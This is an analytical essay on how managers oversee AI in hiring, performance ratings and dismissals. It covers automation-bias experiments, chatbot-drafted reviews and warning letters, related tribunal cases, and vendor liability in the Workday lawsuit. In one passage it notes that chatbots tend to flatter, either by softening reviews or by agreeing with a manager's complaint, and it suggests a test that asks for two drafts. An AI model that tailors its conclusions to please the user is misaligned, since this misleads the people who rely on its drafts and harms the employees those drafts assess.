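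Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. They judged only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an OECD survey whose participants had taken a mathematics test, so each judgment had a right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was.

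| AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions by recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

(The figures combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.)

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls these results "clear and striking", but that is true only of the time recruiters spent. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It came close to statistical significance only when Dell'Acqua also counted how confident the recruiters were (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those without AI. The weaker system seems to have made recruiters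 more alert, but there is little sign that the better one made them lazier than they would have been without AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same table that the 85% system would have done much better with no recruiter. The figures imply that for every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of its 15 errors but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. The same calculation for the 75% system implies that recruiters caught nearly all its errors, which is hard to believe, so these splits are only rough. Collins also doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as with different percentages.

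Given the call-centre company's 134 flags, a reviewer with those habits would remove about 51 of the 98 wrong ones and 8 of the 36 correct ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 27% to 37%, compared with 64% after careful review.

The same habits would do more damage with a more accurate AI. If a system were right 97% of the time, reviewers would correct one or two errors in every 100 cases and create about 21 new ones. People would probably override such a system less often, but recruiters in the experiment still rejected 15% of the recommendations from an AI they knew to be right more than 99% of the time. None of the recruitment systems in these experiments was a current chatbot. Both problems could be greater with one, because people have less reason to check a more accurate system and more correct answers to overturn when they do intervene.

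### Overriding unwelcome ratings

Managers may override an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In an experiment described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, the accounting researchers Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. Each manager could use an algorithm's score for the employee's customer relationships or rely on their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only 42% did when it recommended a low one. The abstract of an earlier version of the research, *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, attributes the difference to managers' wish to stay on good terms with the employee.

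Suppose the call-centre managers dismissed 58% of flags for that reason, whether or not the flags were right. They would clear 57 of the 98 wrong flags and 21 of the 36 correct ones, and 27% of the remaining flags would be correct, as before. An employer could point to the 78 overrides as proof that its managers think for themselves, although their judgement would have added nothing. Fewer workers would be wrongly warned, but dismissing the same share of flags at random would have the same effect.

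Too much overriding may be the more common mistake in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how members of the United States Military Academy at West Point and the general public identify aircraft with a decision aid. Accepting wrong advice occurred in no more than 9% of either sample, and rejecting correct advice was significantly more common in both. No colleague's feelings are at stake in identifying aircraft, so managers' kindness cannot be the only cause of unjustified overrides.

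### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, used evidence of this kind to argue against any reliance on human review as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff may depart from a recommendation, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

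Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. A nominal reviewer is enough to satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Discretion helps only if people override the right recommendations, and American judges have often used it to jail defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing and to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks the usual conditions for meaningful involvement, such as having the authority to disagree and understanding the system, are either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

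His more serious charge is that such rules do harm. Instead of defending a flawed system, an agency can say that a person always makes the final decision. The system then escapes scrutiny, and the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to that person.

Green, who does not conclude that software should decide alone, wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. A private employer has no electorate to approve its plan, but it could test its managers on cases with known answers before relying on their reviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends comparing people working with and without AI and recording how long they take, how many errors they correct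 and how serious the remaining errors are.

The experiments support much of Green's argument, particularly on discrimination, where professionals who knew that an AI used gender still picked up its gender preference. But Green himself acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts which children are at risk. It therefore seems too strong to say that people cannot correct AI recommendations, and more useful to ask why they succeed in some places and fail in others.

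### Changes to the way people review

The best evidence of success in live recruitment comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, they have started with a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances and a lower number means women are less likely to be selected.

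| How Jobindex selected candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

Here, recruiters reduced the AI's bias instead of copying it. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so the recruiters can hardly have been deliberately correcting for each woman. The ratio rose with the attention a candidate received. It was lowest among those whose summary a recruiter had only seen and highest among those the recruiter contacted. This is likely because recruiters who read more of a CV relied on merits that the AI undervalued. The recruiters also had to look for further candidates themselves, which is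 a larger task than approving or rejecting a list.

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard they expected it would be to fill the vacancy, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. The ratio compares women and men across the whole database and does not show who was best qualified. Jobindex does not know which candidates the companies eventually hired.

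The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. This is another reason to reverse a default like Amazon's, under which stopping a warning takes more effort than letting it through.

Letting managers change how the algorithm worked produced the largest measured improvement in their use of unwelcome ratings. When Lin, Cheng and Humphreys let them adjust the weight it gave to different kinds of customer feedback, use of the low rating rose from 42% to 63%, about the same as for the high rating. Letting managers adjust only the final score did not help. According to UNSW BusinessThink, managers who could change the calculation trusted it because they felt they understood it.

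That solves the problem of managers ignoring bad news, but it does not show that they were right to accept it. The employee was hypothetical, and the experiment measured whether managers used the rating, not whether it was accurate. In a real workplace, a manager could also change the weights until a favourite scored well. An employer could instead let managers propose new weights for everyone in the same job, which would keep the ratings comparable and still let managers see how the calculation works.

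Training and information have a weaker record:

- Some of Wilson's participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose applicants. In some comparisons, their choice of applicants who did not fit the stereotype rose by about 13%, but none of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant.
- The researchers who wrote The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* found in an experiment of their own that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.
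- The EU's AI Act requires systems to come in a form that enables reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out. Awareness may not be enough. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the Wilson results as a sign that people can notice an AI's bias and still fail to resist it.

Paying for accuracy does not fully solve the problem either. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, and the European professionals' pay depended on their choices, yet both groups did worse than if they had followed the better systems. In Dell'Acqua's model, incentives work because checking reveals the truth, but a recruiter who is paid more to examine the same résumé may learn nothing new from it.

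### Job applicants and existing staff

This is also the main reason hiring experiments are a limited guide to decisions about flags, warnings and dismissals. In the European experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. The professionals could weigh those facts differently, but they could not discover that one applicant had been ill or that somebody had miscounted another's sums. The call-centre manager can listen to April's calls and ask the employee what happened. The experiments therefore suggest that managers should rarely overrule a good system based on the same data, but they do not show how well managers do when they have found information the system lacked.

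Review time also differs. Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application, and Wilson's participants had less than a minute. A manager with one flag to review can spend half an hour on it, but a manager who spends 20 seconds is much more like the recruiters, regardless of what company policy calls the review.

Reviewers may defer less to AI when they know the work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a familiar task. With so few studies, this pattern is only suggestive, but it favours review by a line manager over review by someone distant who knows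 neither the job nor the worker.

Knowing the employee can help a supervisor judge performance, but it can also bias the rating. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers with strong relationships to their employees gave ratings that were more lenient and varied less. In data from a Taiwanese car dealership, summarised in CSULB's *The Role of Supervisor Incentives*, subjective ratings were also higher where the supervisor and the employee had a longer relationship. But after allowing for objective results, employees with higher subjective ratings went on to perform better, so the supervisors' opinions evidently contained some real information as well as some favouritism.

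An employer can check whether a manager was right to override an AI recommendation more easily for existing staff than for applicants, because it can see their later work and examine the record behind a flag. If a manager clears a flag because the employee received unusually hard complaints, someone else can look at the complaints. Nobody can verify her reason if she clears it because the employee is "a good worker", and a colleague she likes less may get a warning for the same figures. Asking her for a checkable reason whether she clears or upholds a flag would expose both leniency towards friends and uncritical acceptance of the score.

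## Performance reviews and warnings drafted by AI

A manager's written reason is weaker evidence of what she thought if a chatbot wrote it. In October 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank by assets, began letting staff draft year-end reviews with its internal chatbot and set rules for doing so. According to Carrier Management, the bank warns supervisors in its guidelines that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment". Supervisors may not use AI to assign performance scores or to make decisions about pay or promotion. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that the chatbot's text is only a starting point and that whoever submits a review remains responsible for it.

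The bank employs more than 300,000 people, and its chatbot gained 200,000 users within eight months of its launch in 2024, according to Finextra. A supervisor who can ask the chatbot for a paragraph of a review can usually ask it for a rating too, so unless the bank blocks or logs such requests, the ban depends largely on supervisors choosing to follow it.

The ban also leaves room for AI to influence ratings. Suppose a supervisor rates people from 1 to 5, and the chatbot's draft says an employee often lets colleagues down. She reads it and enters a 2. The AI assigned no score, but few supervisors would enter a 4 after reading that description. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, says in Bloomberg Law's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that evaluations "sit at the center of so many other employment decisions", and that any bias in them carries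 over into each later decision. An employer could prevent much of this influence by making supervisors enter the rating before they open the chatbot. Whether the law treats such a draft as an automated decision is a separate question.

### Software that judges first

Talent Signal, a tool from the American payroll and personnel software company Rippling, assesses an employee's first 90 days and labels the employee "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager can then agree or disagree with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The manager therefore reacts to the software's judgement, whereas at JPMorgan a person is supposed to judge before software helps with the writing.

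The software reads the work itself, such as engineers' code and support agents' emails and chats. *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* (2024), by the personnel software analyst Josh Bersin, describes two stages. First, the system measures output, such as closed cases or deals, against a general standard. Then it analyzes how high performers behave, including the language they use, and tries to apply the same rules to everyone else. It has data on each employee's job level but not their age, gender or length of service.

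The second stage can treat a by-product of good work as its cause. If a company's best support agents write long emails because they handle the most complicated accounts, an agent with simple accounts and short emails may look worse than she is. Leaving out gender and age does not fully remove bias, because someone writing in a second language leaves traces of that in every message.

Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal* emphasises that managers can check the system's conclusions. When the system labels an employee "high potential" or "pay attention", the manager gets a detailed report with links to specific work. Houston's appraisers had nothing comparable. But the linked examples are there to support the label. Suppose a support agent handled 300 chats, 12 of them badly, and the report links to six of the 12. The manager could open all six, find each one fairly described and still not learn that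 288 chats went well. To test the label, she would need to read a random sample of the agent's chats.

Rippling agrees that a human must judge the quality of the signal. It calls the early results "promising" but gives no error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool to Evaluate Worker Performance* (2024) reports that the product launched in September 2024. Rippling's 2025 job advert, *Product Lead, Talent Signal*, indicates that the company was still preparing it for general release. Neither Rippling nor JPMorgan appears to have changed its approach in 2026.

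Wipro, an Indian technology services company, uses AI for related tasks but does not appear to have announced an agent that writes appraisals. Wipro's *Reimagining People and Change Operations with WINGS HR* describes a system that combines data on performance, engagement and skills and shows managers which employees may leave. According to Microsoft, Wipro deployed a separate agent in late 2025 that searches emails and chat messages for achievements and helps managers write notes of appreciation. A manager who later consults these notes for a review will find more about people whose good work generates emails than about people who quietly prevent problems.

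### How many managers use AI for reviews

TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?*, from October 2026, reports a Headway survey of 1,000 managers. Of these, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, and 27% had used it to help word uncomfortable conversations. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used AI to draft or revise a review.

That is weak evidence of a decline, because the two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different kinds of manager. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the 2025 ResumeBuilder survey, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and terminations, since it would be odd if managers used AI more often to decide on a dismissal than to write feedback. None of these surveys is official, and a manager who had a chatbot fix her grammar counts the same as one who had it write the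 whole review, so they show little more than that the practice is common.

Estimates of the time saved are also uncertain. International Accounting Bulletin cites Boston Consulting Group as saying that AI could cut the time staff spend drafting reviews by up to 40%.

### How a draft influences the decision

The call-centre manager may sincerely believe that she had made up her mind and only wanted help with the wording. But a one-page draft has to select from a year of work, and she reads the result as a coherent case, so she is unlikely to look for the months it leaves out. Current models can often identify a doubtful comment when they have the surrounding facts. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, therefore went too far when he told Bloomberg Law that machines cannot distinguish fair criticism from unfair, or even relevant information from irrelevant.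 But models often lack the surrounding facts. For example, if a colleague's complaint comes from an old quarrel, the quarrel is probably not in any file.

The type of document the manager requests also determines much of what the AI writes. If she asks for a written warning about a fall from 38 queries a day to 29, she will get firm sentences about expectations and consequences, whereas a request for notes for a conversation about the same fall will produce questions. By asking for a warning, she has chosen how to respond to the fall, perhaps without having considered another type of document.

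Drafts also tend to summarise, which easily turns events into a trait. "Closed fewer queries in April" becomes "has struggled to maintain productivity", and then "lacks focus". An employee can answer the first statement by pointing to the long complaints she received, but she has no record that would prove she is focused. Describing a trait also makes a harsher response seem natural, because a character flaw will presumably last longer than a bad month.

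Finally, a draft can supply reasons for a decision the manager made without any. She may have felt for weeks that an employee was not working out. If the chatbot offers four reasons and she finds them convincing, she may remember them as her own by the time she signs. Automation bias makes this more likely, but it can also happen to a manager who reads every word carefully, because the reasons may all be good even though they weren't why she acted.

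Chatbots also tend to flatter. Carrier Management warns that AI-assisted reviews may therefore be too positive and avoid real problems. This is an inference from how chatbots behave in general, and it assumes that the flattery benefits the employee. But the manager is the one using the chatbot, and if she begins by complaining about an employee, it could just as easily agree with her and produce a review that is too harsh. She can test this by asking for two drafts from the same record, after saying she is pleased with the employee in one case and worried in the other. If the drafts reach opposite conclusions, neither adds anything to her own opinion.

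The evidence on bias in the models is only loosely relevant to reviews. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put statements about six workplace topics to ten language models in 12 languages and collected 43,200 responses. Each statement was paired with one favouring the other side. The models had to agree or disagree on a scale from +2 (strong agreement) to −2 (strong disagreement), and the researchers reversed the sign of the second score in each pair before averaging. For example, a model that agreed that women make better managers (+1) and strongly disagreed that men do (−2, reversed to +2) would score 1.5 in favour of women.

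All ten models favoured female managers and older workers, and treated applicants with a gap in their employment as equally capable. Hicks fears that a tool will instead learn gendered language or harsher scores from a company's old reviews and repeat them more consistently than people would. Both could be true, because a model may give one answer to a direct question about women and men and still use different adjectives in a woman's review than in a man's. An employer can check for this by running the same record under different names and comparing the drafts, which would be much better evidence than the model's answers to direct questions.

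It is also uncertain how employees react to a review they think a machine wrote. Cappelli, the Wharton professor, expects them to discount it. He imagines an employee thinking, "It said I did a good job. Does the boss really think that?" Most employees in the Gartner survey expected algorithms to give fairer reviews than their managers, which seems to conflict with his view. Both may be right, since an employee may trust software to count her closed queries and still want praise to come from someone who means it. If Cappelli is right, AI drafting does the most harm in favourable reviews, where the employee has no figures to dispute and mainly values the manager's opinion.

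### An improvement plan for three missed deadlines

A lot can go wrong in one sentence of an AI draft. In an invented case, an analyst missed three of his 12 deadlines between January and June, two of them during approved medical leave. His manager asks a chatbot for a performance improvement plan, and the draft says that he "consistently misses deadlines and lacks commitment".

| Part of the draft | Kind | What the record supports |
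|---|---|---|
| "misses deadlines" | Fact | He missed 3 of 12 |
| "consistently" | Inference | He met 9 of 12, so the word is wrong |
| "lacks commitment" | Judgement | Nothing, since the record contains dates and no motives |
| No mention of the leave | Omission | Two of the three missed deadlines fell within it |

Omitting the leave does the most damage and is the hardest problem to notice, because there is no wording to object to. Without the leave, the analyst appears to have missed a quarter of his deadlines. He actually missed one of the ten that fell while he was at work, which is not unusual. If an ordinary employee has a 10% chance of missing any one deadline, the chance of missing at least one in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

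The manager may have caused the omission herself. If she typed only that the analyst had missed three deadlines, the chatbot had no information about his leave. If she also gave it his calendar, a good model would probably have detected the overlap, and the fault is in the chatbot's draft. Someone should also ask why two of the deadlines stayed in his name during his leave, since reassigning them was presumably the manager's job.

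An accurate version might read:

> Between January and June you had 12 deadlines and met nine. Two of the other three fell during your approved leave, so I am not counting them. The third was the client report due on 14 May, which you delivered two days late. I would like to hear what caused the delay and whether you need anything from me to avoid another.

The corrected sentence no longer supports an improvement plan, because one late report warrants a conversation at most. The correction has changed the decision, which suggests that the manager had not based the original decision on the evidence.

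If the analyst had instead missed four of the ten deadlines that fell while he was at work, a plan might be fair. It should list the four with their dates, state what he has to achieve and by when, and offer whatever help he needs, but it still shouldn't comment on his commitment.

The improvement target needs as much care as the description of past performance. A chatbot might well suggest that the employee meet nine of the next ten deadlines. An ordinary employee with a 10% chance of missing each deadline would fail that target about 26% of the time, compared with about 7% for a target of eight out of ten. A manager who accepts the chatbot's target because it looks reasonable may dismiss someone whose work has returned to normal.

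### Dismissal letters in court

In a Spanish case similar to the analyst's, a stonemason returned from sick leave to a dismissal letter, dated September 2022, that accused him of deliberately working less. A medical examination had already restricted his exposure to silica dust, and doctors later diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease the dust causes. In October 2024, the High Court of Catalonia upheld a ruling that the dismissal was void because it discriminated against him because of his health. The company had to reinstate him with back pay. *Lo más destacado del área Laboral* (2025), Grant Thornton's newsletter on Spanish labour law, reports that the court also found that the letter gave inadequate reasons and considered that AI had generated it.

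The use of AI does not seem to have determined the outcome of the case. The company could not prove any real reason for the dismissal, and a letter in the owner's own words would have had the same defect. It is also unclear what "AI" means here, given the date. ChatGPT became available to the public only at the end of November 2022, so the letter may have come from a template or an older program. Still, like the analyst's draft, it made an accusation about the employee's effort instead of describing what happened, and it left out the illness.

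In May 2025, the owner of a serviced apartment complex in Australia emailed a housekeeping supervisor that "we have made the difficult decision to remove the Housekeeping Supervisor position". Her employment conditions required him to consult her before deciding. CGLaw's *Dismissed by ChatGPT* quotes the same email as offering a conversation about other roles "before any final steps are taken". The owner argued that he had not meant to announce a final decision. English was not his first language, and he said ChatGPT might not have captured his meaning.

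The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, rejected this in *Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong*. It noted that the owner had repeatedly confirmed the decision in later emails and in his evidence, and had conceded that consultation could at most have extended the employee's notice. The tribunal accepted that the business no longer needed the role but found the dismissal unfair, partly because he had emailed her the news one evening after they had been at work together. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice* reports that the tribunal awarded her one week's pay, A$1,162 before tax, because a proper consultation would have taken about a week.

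CGLaw, an Australian law firm, concludes that employers must check AI-drafted letters for unintended meanings. That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the email reflected what the owner had already decided. A softer draft would only have hidden that decision, and the supervisor would have gone into a consultation that could not change anything.

In an earlier Australian case, a law firm used ChatGPT to draft a text message telling a legal assistant that he had abandoned his job. He had taken nine days of personal leave in two months, arrived late twice and left early without explanation twice, but according to Toten, a freelance writer on workplace matters, he was legitimately on leave when the firm sent the message. The tribunal treated the end of his employment as a dismissal by the firm and let his claim proceed to a hearing. *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal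 case*, from the Western Australian business group CCIWA, describes what appears to be the same dispute and dates the dismissal to March 2024. Like "lacks commitment", "abandoned" went beyond the attendance record, because it is a claim about what the assistant intended.

No court or tribunal in Britain, Australia or Spain appears to have ruled on a warning or an improvement plan that AI wrote, but British lawyers are preparing for such disputes. *Generative AI and dismissal* (Rhodes and Hornsey, 2026) cites no decided case involving AI but explains how existing law would apply. When an employer dismisses someone for misconduct, a tribunal asks, among other things, whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief. If the manager relied on a chatbot to assess the evidence, the tribunal may doubt that she held any belief of her own,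 even if she says she agreed with it. If she relied on a summary that left out context or misstated the evidence, her grounds may not have been reasonable.

Rhodes and Hornsey base part of this argument on the claim that AI only predicts the next word and cannot form a belief. Many people would dispute that description of current models, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it. The tribunal asks what the employer believed, and even a correct analysis isn't the manager's belief if she never examined it.

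They also expect tribunals to count prompts, uploaded files and the chatbot's output as documents that an employer may have to hand over. A tribunal could then compare what the manager asked for with what the evidence showed. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) cautions that tribunals are overloaded, so if an employee asks only whether the employer used ChatGPT, they will probably dismiss the question as a fishing expedition. A narrow request has a better chance. The analyst, for instance, could ask for the prompt that led to the word "consistently", since his case would depend on whether his manager knew about the nine deadlines he had met.

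### A procedure for drafting

These cases and the analyst's plan suggest an order of work for any document that could count against someone:

1. Before opening the chatbot, the manager notes what she proposes to do and why. Three lines are enough.
2. She gives the chatbot those notes and the whole relevant record, including the deadlines the worker met and the dates of approved absences, but not the medical reasons for them.
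3. She traces every factual sentence in the draft to an entry in the record and deletes any she cannot trace.
4. She removes claims about character and motive, and puts the events in their place.
5. She shows the worker the draft as a proposal, listens to the answer, and changes or drops the document if the answer warrants it.
6. She makes the final decision and signs.
7. She keeps her notes, the prompts, the drafts and a record of what the worker said.

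The first step has to remain provisional, or the fifth becomes the kind of consultation that failed in *Lord*. If an employer is considering dismissal for misconduct, it should hold the hearing before any drafting. Rhodes and Hornsey say the manager should review the evidence herself, decide which allegations to uphold and only then use AI, with a prompt that sets out her decision and reasons.

Managers disagree about whether a person should write something before using AI. David Walton, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that employers should start with text a person wrote and avoid having AI produce a whole review from disorganised notes. Levick, the executive at Ramp, uses AI at every stage to summarise colleagues' feedback and the employee's work, although he considers the resulting review his own. A manager who reads a summary first will probably base her view on what it includes,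 but one who writes first may rely on whatever happened last month.

The second step can address both problems if she also asks the chatbot what in the record contradicts her notes. In the analyst's case, a good answer would list the nine deadlines he met and the two weeks he was ill. She may ignore that answer, but it will be in the file, and someone can ask her about it later.

Tracing sentences catches invented details and wrong figures but not omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to trace. The procedure therefore needs the full record at the start and the worker's answer near the end, when the analyst would have quickly mentioned his leave.

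Dated notes from before a manager first prompted the AI are much better evidence that she made the decision herself than her signature is. However, she could write the notes insincerely or have another chatbot write them.

### The cost in time

All this can use up the time the AI saved. The following calculation shows when that happens, using invented figures apart from Boston Consulting Group's 40%. A manager has 15 staff, and each review takes her two hours without AI. Fourteen of the reviews are routine, and she spends five minutes on notes and 15 on checking the draft for each. The other employee may need an improvement plan, so she spends ten minutes on notes, 25 on tracing sentences and 30 on hearing the employee.

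| | If AI saves 40% | If AI saves 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved per document | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Net saving on each routine review | 28 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Net saving on the improvement plan | −17 minutes | −41 minutes |
| Net saving for the whole team | 6 hours 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

At the consultancy's upper limit, the manager saves most of a working day. At half that limit, she saves almost nothing. The improvement plan takes longer with AI in both cases, but this overstates the time the procedure adds, because it includes half an hour she should spend hearing the worker whoever writes the document. Without that half-hour, the plan takes 13 minutes less with AI in the first case and 11 minutes more in the second.

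The objection is therefore fairly strong for documents that can lead to dismissal, and a manager who writes one herself loses little. It is weaker for routine reviews, where an employer could also shorten the checks. Software that links each sentence of a draft to the entry behind it, as Talent Signal links its labels to pieces of work, would reduce the tracing to a few clicks. Scherer suspects that companies invest in these tools mainly to reduce managers' work, but an employer that plans on the full 40% leaves no time for anyone to find out about the medical leave.

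## Who answers for a wrong decision: manager, employer or vendor

Suppose nobody corrects the improvement plan, and the analyst loses his job over deadlines he missed while he was ill. His manager signed the plan, his employer gave her the chatbot but little time to check its work, and a vendor supplied the software. In the United States, where the best-known case against a vendor is under way, he would normally sue his employer. He might also be able to sue the vendor or the manager, depending on which law the dismissal broke.

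A wrong dismissal may not break any law. In every US state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone for a bad reason or none, unless a contract, a union agreement or a specific law forbids it. If the call-centre company dismisses an employee because its software miscounted her queries, the miscount alone gives her no claim. She would have a much stronger claim if the software miscounted more often for disabled employees. This is why American disputes about AI at work are so often about discrimination.

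### Why the employer normally remains liable

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, applies to employers. A company acts only through people and tools, so the law would achieve little if a company could disown their decisions. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, found nothing in the federal discrimination laws that treats handing a task to software differently from handing it to a person. An employer that buys a discriminatory tool is therefore in much the same position as one that hires a discriminatory recruiter.

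Holding the employer responsible is also practical, because only the employer can give the analyst his job back, remove the plan from his file or reassign deadlines during the next person's leave. If a court could hold only the vendor liable, it could award him money but could not order any of these remedies.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American vendor. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers. Each employer might have had an innocent reason to reject him, so a lawsuit against the vendor could show a pattern that separate lawsuits against the employers probably would not have.

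Title VII counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Mobley's lawyers argue that the companies made Workday their agent by letting its software do part of their hiring. In July 2024, Lin held that this was plausible because the software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

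Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday intentionally discriminated. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason, regardless of intent.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin gives preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination |
| July 2025 | She extends the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday bought in 2024 |
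| January 2026 | Workday argues that job applicants cannot bring this kind of age claim at all |
| March 2026 | Workday asks to appeal that point before trial, and Mobley's side files a third amended complaint |
| June 2026 | Workday fails to stop the case, after also disputing that California law applies |

The case concerns hiring, and no court has found Workday liable. A judge who allows a claim to proceed assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. Mobley still has to prove that the software disadvantaged people like him and that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In September 2026, Chang expected a ruling on the evidence within a few years.

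The group claim may be the largest of its kind. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, though one person can send hundreds. Workday may exclude a customer by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings or never screened anyone with the AI features. Workday can also ask the court to break up the group later.

Workday's argument about age has some support, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. A California court decided the opposite in 2017. Workday says that decision lost its basis in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear laws. Lin replied that the 2017 decision had not depended on such deference. The dispute over applicants matters little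 for warnings and dismissals, because in 2005 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact age claims by existing employees.

Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called Workday's argument about California law "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported on 23 June 2026 that the company had to face the claims. The law firm Maynard Nexsen lists the surviving claims as disparate impact by race, sex, disability and age under federal law, and by race, gender and age under California law.

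### Vendors that decide and vendors that supply a tool

Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet program to sort workers by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The program's maker would not be an agent, because it decided nothing. Chang, who argues for vendor liability, builds on this example a general test that a vendor is an agent if its product carries real weight in the decision. Title VII defines an employer the same way for dismissals as for hiring, so the test could extend to systems that flag and score existing staff.

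| Product | Who decides | Likely result under Chang's test |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that lists employees below the company's own target | The employer, when it sets the target | Tool |
| A chatbot that words a warning the manager has already chosen | The manager | Tool |
| Software that labels an employee, after which the manager agrees or disagrees | Depends on whether managers really consider the label | Uncertain |
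| Software that dismisses people by the vendor's own formula, without review | The vendor's system | Agent |

Chang treats a general chatbot as a tool, citing *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer and recognised the error within about 90 minutes. Chang reasons that the journalist chose the prompt and judged the output, so the decision remained his. A manager who asks the chatbot whether to dismiss someone and follows its recommendation hands over much more of the decision than the journalist did, but she chooses to do so, and OpenAI has not offered to take over the task.

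Under agency law, an agent must be subject to the control of whoever it acts for. This is a difficulty for the theory, because an employer cannot see inside Workday's model or direct each rejection. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employer can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, which also treats professionals as agents even when their clients cannot direct their expert judgement. No higher court has yet ruled on whether this reading applies to software.

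If recruiters almost never overrule a system's recommendation, Chang would treat it like an automatic rejection and the vendor as an agent. The vendor could then be liable for the same product at one company and not at another, depending on how carefully each company's staff work. A low override rate may also mean that the system is accurate. Rejection within minutes is better evidence that the system made the decision, because nobody could have read the file, but it can also result from a fixed question the employer set, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence.

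Chang points out that staffing agencies have faced this liability for decades and survived, which answers vendors' likely objection that it would ruin them. Chang adds that Workday already negotiates contracts with its more than 10,000 customers on who bears legal costs. Suppose a court awards a dismissed worker $100,000 against both the employer and the vendor. The worker can collect from either, and the contract between the two may then require one to repay the other. A small employer with no bargaining power may end up paying for a vendor's mistake it had no means of finding.

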